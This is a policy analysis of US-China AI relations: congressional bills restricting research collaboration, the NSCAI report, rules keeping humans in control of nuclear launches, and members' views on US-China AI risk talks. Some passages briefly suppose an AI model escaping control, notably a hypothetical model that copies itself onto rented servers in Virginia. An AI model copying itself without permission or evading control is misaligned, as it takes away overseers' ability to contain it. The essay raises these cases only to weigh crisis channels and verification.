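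The clause took effect quickly. *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (Federal Times, 2011) reported that NASA had suspended its working groups with China's space agency and its one active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which covered geodynamics.

People disagree about how much the exception helps. Mike Gold, who then chaired an industry advisory committee on space, argued in The Space Review that the clause is not a prohibition, since it requires only "two common sense steps", FBI clearance and notice to Congress. But the article noted that cooperation had been limited to areas such as aviation and Earth science. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* concluded that the clause had in practice stalled cooperation completely. The Moon rocks show that this is slightly overstated, but officials have little incentive to certify "no risk", since they get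 little credit for successful cooperation and take the blame if something goes wrong.

NASA has also broadened its reading of the clause without a new vote in Congress. In February 2021 it began telling applicants that "China" includes Chinese universities, an interpretation that the clause's wording does not directly support, according to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* tells researchers not to share NASA-funded data directly with Chinese universities or publish bilateral papers with their staff. Because the clause covers only bilateral work, adding a German co-author might make an otherwise forbidden paper lawful, even though China would learn just as much from it.

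The Select Committee on the CCP's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (May 2026) identified hundreds of NASA-supported papers that might have broken the rule. The committee found them by searching for papers with Chinese co-authors that acknowledged NASA funding. This is a reasonable way to find cases worth checking, but scientists often thank all their funders, including ones that paid for other work. NASA has since told some grantees that they may be in violation, according to R&D World.

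It is hard to tell whether the clause has made the United States safer. China has built a space station and brought back rocks from the far side of the Moon without NASA's help, though it might have done so faster with that help.

### What safety researchers may share

The export rules now do not restrict most academic AI research. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* traces this to a Reagan administration directive that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. The controls on civilian technology with military uses do not cover technology that arises from such research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy conditions. They can then work on it even with Chinese colleagues. If they do not intend to publish, they may need a licence, depending on the technology, its recipient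 and its intended use.

None of the bills contains an exemption for safety research, so their effect depends on how researchers share it.

| Activity | Export rules now | Hawley bill | SAFE Research Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an alignment method | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed, but a Chinese co-author could cost the researcher funding | Allowed, unless a federal grant pays for work with a listed partner |
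| Sending an evaluation privately to a Chinese laboratory | May need a licence | Banned | Could cost funding, or need an agency's permission | Banned if a federal grant pays and the laboratory is listed |
| Holding a joint safety workshop | Allowed for published or openly presented work | Banned in most forms | Could cost funding | Banned if a federal grant pays and a listed partner takes part |

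Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A researcher in Boston who found a better way to stop a model from lying to its users could post it online today, and engineers at DeepSeek could read it the same day. Of the bills, only Hawley's proposed export ban might prohibit this.

The private evaluation is the hardest case. Suppose she had instead written 200 questions that test whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus. Publishing them would spoil the test and might help a terrorist, but if she kept them secret, the protection for published research would not apply. She would normally need a licence to send them to Zhipu, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations in January 2025. She might not need one to send them to a Chinese laboratory that is not on the list, unless they contained controlled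 information about viruses.

Hawley's bill would forbid a researcher to send questions from her AI safety work to any Chinese laboratory. The SAFE Research Act would require her to get an agency's written permission if the questions came from a federal grant that had ended within the last five years and the laboratory counted as hostile. Sending them during the grant could count as a forbidden affiliation. The rules are therefore strictest for safety work that researchers have good reason to keep secret.

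A workshop would be legal today if the speakers kept to published work or opened the meeting to the public. Under Hawley's bill, an American who explained her published paper to a professor from Tsinghua University would be passing him research information directly, even if they met in Singapore. The SAFE Research Act would not ban the workshop, but if a university's computer science department signed an agreement to run it with Beihang, the whole university could lose its Pentagon funding, including money for work on body armour.

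Another approach, modeled on the Wolf Amendment, would let an official certify a workshop as low-risk in advance. NASA's experience is not encouraging, because it is much harder to certify that a discussion of AI poses "no risk" than to certify the same of moon rocks.

### Can safety research be separated?

The bills' sponsors talk mostly about "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, rather than AI safety, but their reasoning also applies to safety research. Much of the research that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about safety, showed that they could train a system by having people choose the better of two attempts. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT. A Chinese laboratory that learned it in 2017 would have gained a commercial and perhaps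 a military advantage. A developer can also use an evaluation to find out what its model does badly and needs to improve.

Joint research also reveals more than a published paper does. A visiting colleague learns which experiments failed and which settings matter, and this can save months of work. This seems the best reason to restrict joint work without restricting publication, which is roughly what the SAFE Research Act does.

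Scientists reply that the government should judge projects one at a time. The university associations quoted the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance, which found that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit achieved by placing controls on fundamental research". They also argued that collaboration shows Americans where China is ahead, and that ending it "foists a blindfold on the United States". The universities have an interest in keeping their grants and partners, and the Pentagon has since become much stricter. But the argument about learning from China has some merit. Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* notes that China now publishes almost twice as many scientific articles as the United States.

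Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* offers some evidence that ending research ties with China could harm American science. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists' ties to China, American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less, and the quality of their work declined. This was true even of those whose research neither the institutes nor China had funded. The study covers medicine and biology, so the effect in AI could differ, and it does not measure any harm the investigations may have prevented.

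The overlap between safety and capability research is a good reason for caution about particular methods, but it varies a great deal. A safety researcher who discovers a cheaper way to train models should probably not present it at a workshop in Beijing. There is less reason to withhold a method for stopping people from removing a model's safeguards. Criminals can already remove them cheaply from Zhipu's latest open-weight model. If a researcher in Boston found a way to prevent this, the United States would want Zhipu to have it as soon as possible, but if she could not safely publish it, Hawley's bill would make it illegal for her to send it to Zhipu.

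## The 2021 AI commission, nuclear weapons and talks with Beijing

In March 2021, almost four years before Hawley proposed to end AI research with China, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) advised against doing so in its final report. Congress had created the commission, chaired by Eric Schmidt, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The commissioners wanted the United States to beat China in AI while also talking to it. Their proposal that only people should be able to order the use of nuclear weapons has since appeared in both a US statute and a joint statement by the two countries' presidents.

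### Competing and talking

In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the NSCAI report, the commissioners wrote that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States as the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. But they thought that cutting all ties could hurt Americans, because researchers and companies in the two countries learned so much from each other. They recommended "targeted disentanglement", which meant cutting ties in key sectors without ending joint AI research or all trade in technology. For example, the government might block a chip sale to an army laboratory in Beijing but allow a joint paper on reading X-rays.

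The commission also proposed two sets of government talks. The first would cover science and technology. In these talks, the State Department would look for joint projects on problems such as climate change and natural disasters, and each side could raise complaints, for example about intellectual property. The talks would lead to research exchanges involving staff and data.

The second, a "strategic security dialogue", was a risk dialogue in which military, diplomatic and security officials would discuss how AI in weapons might start or widen a war that neither side wanted. NSCAI (2021) explained in its blueprint for action that the two sets of talks should stay separate so that disputes over the wider relationship would not interrupt the talks on escalation. The worry was realistic, but separation would protect the talks only if both governments respected it. In July 2024 Beijing suspended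 talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The United States already had such a dialogue with Russia, but China had resisted one for nearly a decade. The commissioners were encouraged that Chinese experts had discussed the safety of military AI with Americans in unofficial meetings.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* describes what the officials would discuss. Suppose that American and Chinese drone boats near Taiwan both run software that treats a sudden approach as an attack. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel, the other fires, and the first fires back before anyone ashore understands what happened. The commissioners wanted American officials to argue for rigorous testing of such systems, and wanted each side to explain where it thought a conventional conflict could escalate quickly. The two sides might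 agree on practical precautions in later talks.

Much of this came from arms control experts, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. They had also asked for automated "tripwires" in command systems, which would block an escalatory step until a person approved it.

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They trusted the Pentagon's procedures for testing these weapons and saw little evidence that its competitors had equally rigorous ones. Their doubts about competitors' testing were also a reason to talk with Beijing, since a badly tested Chinese weapon could sink an American ship by mistake.

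### Who may order a nuclear launch

The commissioners asked the government to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. American policy already required the president's explicit authorisation, so the statement would have changed nothing in practice. The commissioners thought it would still help, because other countries would have less reason to fear a surprise attack launched by an American AI system and might make the same promise.

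In a footnote, the commissioners recommended using AI in nuclear early warning, for instance to compare several sensors and weed out false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. Better software might make fewer such mistakes, but an officer who trusted it might be slower to doubt it. A promise to leave the decision to a person does not restrict the use of AI to produce the information that person relies on.

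### The 2023 launch bill

On 26 April 2023 the Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. The bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, without "meaningful human control", which it defined as human control of the targets and of the time, location and manner of use. The ban would therefore have covered a system that chose its own targets, even if the president had ordered the attack.

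The bill's findings quote the NSCAI's recommendation in full, including the part about seeking commitments from Russia and China. The operative sections leave that part out. They would have restrained only the United States and did not direct the president to ask Beijing for anything.

The House bill had 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. ProPublica (2023) lists no Republican cosponsor for it and no action after that day. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

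Markey was promoting the bill on Capitol Hill the day Biden met Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. Rumours had circulated of a deal to ban AI in weapons, including nuclear warheads, but the presidents agreed only that their experts would meet. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Markey as saying that the country needed a law in any case, because nothing Xi told Biden was "binding on the next two presidents". He was right that a statute would stop a later American president from quietly changing the policy, though only Beijing can rule out automating China's launches.

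### The Lima statement and the 2024 law

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the United States and China had never made such a statement before, but that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. A reporter noted that China had recently refused to back a document on military AI from a conference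 in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain why Beijing had changed its position. He also had no assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would keep to the statement.

The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) objected that the Biden-Xi statement was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the statement the most significant result of official AI talks that had otherwise achieved little.

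Few members of Congress seem to have commented on the Lima statement at the time. The closest Congress came to a response was Section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, whose text the House Armed Services Committee released three weeks later. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the section to Biden and Xi's agreement. But Encode, an advocacy group that helped with the section, describes extensive work with both chambers' Armed Services committees in its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, so drafting had probably begun before Lima.

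AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One safeguard is the principle that requires human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Another is checking that orders are genuine. If a missile crew relied on an AI system for that check and the system accepted a forgery, the crew would turn the launch keys even though no president had decided to use the weapons. The Lima statement does not mention this danger.

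In other ways the section is weaker than the 2023 bill. It does not cut off funding or restrict the use of AI to choose targets, and it includes praise for AI's potential in early warning and planning. Like the operative parts of the bill, it applies only to the United States and requires nothing of China.

### What Congress and Trump added in 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Another Senate bill would have barred the Pentagon from using AI to execute a launch, according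 to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed forbidding the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but eight days later the committee did not include that ban. The 2023 bill had covered targets too. Senators may have left them out because military planners want help sorting through thousands of possible targets. That seems a reasonable use if people check the results, but less so if a president has ten minutes to choose among attack plans that nobody has had time to check.

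If Congress enacts the ban, it will turn a statement of policy into a prohibition. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the final bill.

Lieu and Markey took up the half of the NSCAI's recommendation that their bill had left out. On 15 September 2026 they wrote to Trump, who was about to meet Xi, and urged him to get Xi to commit China to human control of nuclear launches. IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026) quotes them as writing that the United States "already requires" this, citing Section 1638. That overstates the section, which contains no means of enforcement. Their request was also close to what Xi had already affirmed in Lima. A second affirmation could still be useful, because it would show that the principle had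 survived a change of American president.

The September meeting produced a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two presidents discussed military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement after the meeting that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It also cited China's state news agency, Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

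Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement but much less clear. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. But if people must take part in every military decision, the United States would have to switch off the automatic guns that its warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. The Senate committee had just urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and related AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

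### Why opponents of other contact can support it

Three months before Buck cosponsored the nuclear bill, he and Hawley had proposed a nationwide ban on TikTok. The launch rule is consistent with that proposal because it gives China no chips, data or research. It also protects the sole authority to order a nuclear strike, which presidents of both parties already claim. The rule does not depend on any commitment from China, so members of Congress who expect Beijing to break every promise can still vote for it.

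For the same reason, the votes and cosponsors are weak evidence of support for talks. Republicans have backed limits on what American forces may do with AI, but the request for a commitment from Xi came from two Democrats, in a letter they could send without anyone else's approval.

Some nuclear specialists doubted that the subject deserved much attention. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalled that people in his field generally responded that they had plenty of other problems, including how many more weapons the country needed and delays in replacing old ones.

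### Promises that nobody can check

The NSCAI conceded that a pledge of human control would be hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. Even an inspector who read the software could not be sure that nobody would change it later.

NSCAI replied that the pledges could still be stabilising, but wrongly compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check achieves nothing. Reassurance can help with the easier problem the commissioners went on to describe, in which each government would prefer to keep people in charge and might automate its launches only for fear that the other was doing so.

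A Chinese promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches may not help very much, because a government that was secretly automating its launches would make the same promise. But the United States loses little if China lies. It would be weaker if it scrapped 500 warheads in return for a false Chinese promise to do the same, but it has good reasons to keep people in charge of its own weapons whatever China does, including the risk of a false alarm. The main danger is that American officials might come to rely on the pledge and stop looking for signs that China was breaking it.

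The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon and the Energy Department to develop ways to show another country, without revealing military secrets, that an AI weapon works as intended. They thought legally binding limits would probably have to wait for such methods.

They admitted that a pledge probably would not sway a leader who trusted machines more than his own officers to carry out a launch order. Fear of a surprise attack can also lead a government to rely on machines. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American strike had killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. The outside world learned about the system only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. China, which long had far fewer missiles than the United States, could have similar fears. A one-sentence pledge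 would not remove them, but in a strategic dialogue American officials could at least ask Beijing about them.

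## Members of Congress and talks with China on the risks of advanced AI

Some members of Congress want American officials to raise much more with Beijing than a pledge about nuclear launches. At a Select Committee hearing in June 2025, one member asked for an international agreement on AI. By September 2026, 17 senators were urging Trump to discuss with Xi how both countries develop and test their most powerful models. Members who favour talks disagree about what the talks should produce, and some of their colleagues think China would only exploit any talks.

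### The hearing of June 2025

Moolenaar chaired the hearing on 25 June, the day he and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. He described AI as the technology at the centre of "a new Cold War", and most members asked how to win it, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Ritchie Torres called for "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that the comparison was partly wrong because private companies had created the technology.

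Krishnamoorthi was more worried about AI itself. He played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which humans fight machines that have escaped their control, and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The bill would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He thought nobody, American or Chinese, should release AGI until it was known to be safe.

The bill was still a plan, and he did not mention talks with Beijing when he described it. An American law could keep an unsafe Chinese system off the American market, but it could not stop a laboratory in China from building the system or losing control of it.

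Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether everyone would suffer even if the United States had managed its own AI well. She ran out of time and requested written answers. Most arguments for a risk dialogue start from that question, though she did not call for a dialogue herself.

Mark Beall came closest to answering her. He had helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre and now ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall said the United States was in one race for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted it to win, and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". If very powerful and uncontrollable systems looked imminent, he said, the United States should consider "a narrow dialogue with China" about reducing the risks.

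Beall (2025) went further in his written testimony, where he said that the two countries might need a treaty and that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He left both statements out of his speech. In the written version, he also did not call for talks to wait until dangerous systems are close. This seems wiser, because officials who had never met would find it hard to agree within a few months on how to inspect each other's data centres. Clark told the same hearing that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

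Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, was the member who asked for an agreement. He wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries could do with AI "at the extremes", mainly in war. He argued that domestic rules were not enough because he worried more about China than about whether Americans would follow them. He also insisted that the United States had to stay ahead because regulating from behind would be hard.

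Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, told Moulton that "we are so far from that at this point" because nobody knew how AI would develop. He preferred to start with allies. That uncertainty is a good objection to a detailed treaty, which would have to limit weapons that do not exist yet, but a weaker objection to talks, because officials who are unsure what is coming have more reason to find out what the other side expects.

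Moulton also sent written questions about which international norms the United States should insist on and how to get them. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) recommended tighter chip controls, which he said would preserve America's "bargaining position in establishing international norms". He added that a well-funded Bureau of Industry and Security could enforce those controls and verify future agreements. He did not suggest approaching Beijing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, so it has a stake in what Clark recommended.

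Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quoted him as a sign of the new mood. But his fear led him to ask whether too much attention to safety might slow the country down, and Mahnken answered, "Absolutely."

Other members were interested in rules for American companies. Ro Khanna asked whether outside checks on high-risk AI should be compulsory. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about systems that could do their own research and development. In 2026 he and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office said it would also let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident. None of this is support for talks with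 China, although American officials could propose a shutdown rule to Beijing.

### Sanders and a ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has asked for much more than anyone did at that hearing. In late April 2026 he brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol to discuss how the two countries could cooperate on AI, which he considers an existential threat. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described this as a break with both parties, which mostly treat AI as a race with China.

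Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the panel that the real race was a global one to build safe and reliable models. He acknowledged the rivalry between the United States and China but wanted "safe zones" for cooperation on safety. His colleague Zeng Yi thought loss of control depended on whether people handed decisions to AI and whether they could tell when and how to step in, according to excerpts in Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. David Krueger of the University of Montreal estimated that AI laboratories could develop superintelligence within five years, Responsible Statecraft reported.

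Mahnken had told the Select Committee he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. The panel suggests he was wrong about Chinese experts. It is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would agree to, and Beijing has reason to like Xue's argument that there is no US-China race.

On 11 May, three days before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed the news that they would discuss AI. In his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he wanted the two governments to let leading scientists share technical information and draw up red lines for dangerous AI behaviour. He also wanted "progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence", which he defined as a mind that is smarter than any human and could operate beyond human control.

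These requests would require very different levels of commitment. Scientists could start meeting next month without committing either government to anything. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, and negotiators would have to decide exactly what it banned. There is no agreed measure of superintelligence, so they would probably have to limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. Developers could then get around the limit by training models more efficiently.

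Sanders compared the task to the arms control that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and inspectors from each country watched the other destroy them. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree on a great deal, but watching a laboratory delete an AI model would not prove that the model was gone, because the laboratory could have kept a copy.

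He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a bill that would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes an AI safety law. The pause would not depend on China doing the same, so a senator could support his call for talks and still vote against the bill.

### How senators received Trump's talks

Trump and Xi agreed at the May summit to start talks on AI between their governments. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, called the planned meeting the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Bessent had said the talks would cover "best practices" for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

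Senators' views on talks with China did not divide neatly by party. Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?* reported that James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, was in favour. He thought the two leading developers of AI needed some kind of international agreement, and that China would see AI as a threat to its culture much as Americans did to theirs. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was "not opposed" but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, did not "see the path right now". He doubted China could be trusted and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft.

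Blumenthal has worked with Hawley for years on rules for American AI companies, so his doubts did not come from indifference to AI's dangers.

Ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also responded to the May summit. They wrote that dialogue between the two countries was "important to maintain", but that Trump had failed to advance any objective important to Americans. They endorsed diplomacy in general, which is not enough to count all ten as supporters of talks on AI risk.

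### Talking to a government that might cheat

Jim Banks, who introduced the 2026 research bill with Moolenaar, gave the most carefully reasoned Republican position in a letter on 13 May to Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and three other senior officials. The letter is in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks thought it "wholly appropriate" for Trump to discuss AI in Beijing but considered a "grand bargain" naive. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party had a long history of breaking its commitments, and that an AI agreement would be harder to monitor than a nuclear one.

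He therefore proposed what he called a simple test: if the United States should adopt a policy for its own security even knowing that China might cheat, American officials should ask China to adopt it too.

If American companies had to check, before releasing a model, whether it would help someone make a dangerous virus, Americans would be safer even if no Chinese company did the same. American officials could therefore propose this rule to Beijing and lose nothing if Beijing lied about following it. If Chinese companies did follow it, a terrorist would have fewer models to turn to.

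Banks gave no list of policies that would pass and asked the administration to draw one up. Applied to some common proposals, his test might give these results:

| Policy | Worth adopting if China cheats? | What Americans gain if China complies |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for help with biological weapons | Yes | Fewer dangerous models for terrorists to use |
| Be able to shut down a powerful system | Yes | Less risk from an accident in China |
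| Protect model weights from thieves | Yes | Less risk that criminals steal a Chinese model |
| Stop developing superintelligence | No, if the lead matters as much as Banks thinks | Less risk that anyone loses control of one |

In the last row, each government might be willing to stop, but only if it were sure the other had stopped. Agreements matter most in such cases because neither side will act alone. Banks's test rules out such agreements, which protects Americans from being cheated but also limits what they can gain.

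Talks are probably needed even for policies that each country should want anyway, because governments do not always know what is in their interest. If American testers discovered that a common training method made models easier to hijack, Chinese developers might be glad to hear it and fix the problem without any agreement.

Sanders would stop short of superintelligence, whereas Banks wants the United States to get closer to it before China does. Banks named one threshold that "America must reach" first, a system better than people at making breakthroughs in AI. A year earlier, Beall had described a similar threshold to Moran as the "very clear red line in which the danger starts". Banks also wrote that people may not be able to keep powerful systems under control. He wants the United States to win and manage the risks along the way, but he does not explain what it should do if its companies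 reach the threshold first and cannot control what they have built.

### Geneva, September and Shenzhen

The Geneva talks of May 2024 seem to have drawn little comment from members of Congress. The US-China Commission criticised them that autumn as part of what it called surface-level engagement. Even supporters of new talks have been lukewarm about past ones. In a commentary before the May 2026 summit, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the administration was right to discuss AI with China but called scepticism about official dialogue "appropriate".

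On September 23, 2026, the day before Xi's planned meeting with Trump in the United States, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators wrote to Trump, "We support this dialogue." The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes their aim as a formal agreement. They wanted the two presidents to discuss standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to check that each side was complying.

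The 17 senators asked for less than Sanders, since they did not propose a ban, and for more than Banks, who does not believe such an agreement would hold. They did not explain how verification would work. Because they were not drafting a treaty, they also did not have to decide what the United States would offer in return.

The White House announced the new AI dialogue on 25 September. According to CBS News, it said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This is confusing because Trump's officials use the term for AI in general, according to Rediff, so an official who reports progress on "super intelligence" may be talking about chatbots. Sanders uses it for a technology that does not exist yet and that he wants to ban.

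The senators quoted in IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* mostly argued about issues other than AI talks. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the two presidents for working constructively and noted that Bessent had discussed AI directly with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. He also warned that the United States had to keep its lead. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store", but his complaints were about farm exports and rare-earth minerals. Jeff Merkley objected that Republicans had blocked his resolution against Chinese harassment of critics abroad.

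Their criticism is therefore weak evidence that they opposed a risk dialogue. Some members saw no conflict between talking to Xi and criticising him. Lankford, for example, supported the AI talks in May and signed a letter in September asking Trump to press Xi to release imprisoned pastors.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Few members seem to have responded publicly to this part of the summit. Trump's position leaves little room for the agreement that Cantwell and her colleagues wanted or Sanders's treaty, but it does not rule out the narrower exchanges that Banks would accept.

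### Do both countries face the same danger?

Supporters of talks with China usually begin with dangers that cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and predicted that Chinese models would probably be able to do so soon. A Chinese model could then do as much damage in the United States as an American one. Within four months of that prediction, an American developer judged that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos at cyberattacks.

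Bessent's aim of keeping such models away from criminals depends partly on Beijing. Only the Chinese government can stop Zhipu from publishing its model weights, and it will be more likely to do so if someone explains why it should.

Opponents can reply that a shared danger does not give both sides the same interests. Chinese companies win customers around the world by giving models away, so Beijing might accept some risk of crime to keep those customers, or might ask for something in return for restricting the models. These are good reasons to expect hard bargaining, but they apply to almost any negotiation. Beijing also has some reason to act even if the United States offers nothing, because Chinese banks can be robbed too.

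### A call in a crisis

Talks could also help after something has gone wrong. For example, a model in a Shenzhen laboratory might copy itself onto rented servers in Virginia. If the laboratory told Beijing and Beijing told Washington within an hour, the cloud company could shut the servers down. Without a warning, American officials would find unexplained Chinese software spreading through the data centre and might well treat it as an attack.

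Past incidents give reason to doubt that Beijing would call. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A channel would require few resources and save time whenever Beijing wanted to talk, but it cannot make a government admit an embarrassing accident or answer the phone. Officials would also have to agree beforehand on what to report, since laboratory staff who lose control of a small model for ten minutes may not think it worth mentioning. The main risk for the United States is that its officials wait for China to call when it is not going to.

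### Would Beijing use talks to delay controls?

In 2024, the US-China Commission accused China of using the promise of talks to weaken American competition. An administration that wants a successful summit may hesitate to announce new chip controls the week before, and Beijing could prolong the delay by continuing to offer meetings.

So far the record on AI does not fit this well. The Commerce Department released its rule on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen summit. Rediff reported that after the meeting Bessent told CNBC the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. But this is only one case, and nobody outside the government knows which controls officials considered and dropped.

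The administration loosened controls on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips before its first AI dialogue with China, so that dialogue cannot be the cause. Such concessions are more likely in trade negotiations. Chuck Schumer and other Senate Democrats worried about this in October 2025, when they urged Trump "not to negotiate away" national security before he met Xi in South Korea. Their letter concerned trade and technology, and it is not evidence that Schumer opposes talks about AI accidents.

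### Secrets and promises

How far Blumenthal's worry about theft applies depends on what the two sides share. American officials could tell Beijing that a model had escaped without revealing how it was trained. They could also agree on a list of dangerous behaviours, such as a model copying itself without permission, since scientists in both countries already discuss these in public.

Sharing detailed tests for such behaviour would be much riskier, because developers can also use them to improve their models. Giving Chinese experts access to an unreleased American model would be riskier still. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos. Sanders's proposal to let scientists share technical information would need a clear rule about what they may share, and his statement does not include one.

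The best argument against an ambitious agreement is that compliance would be hard to verify. American satellites might find a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, but they could not show whether its chips were training a superintelligence or recommending videos. Inspectors could learn more by examining the chips and records of their use, but each country would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

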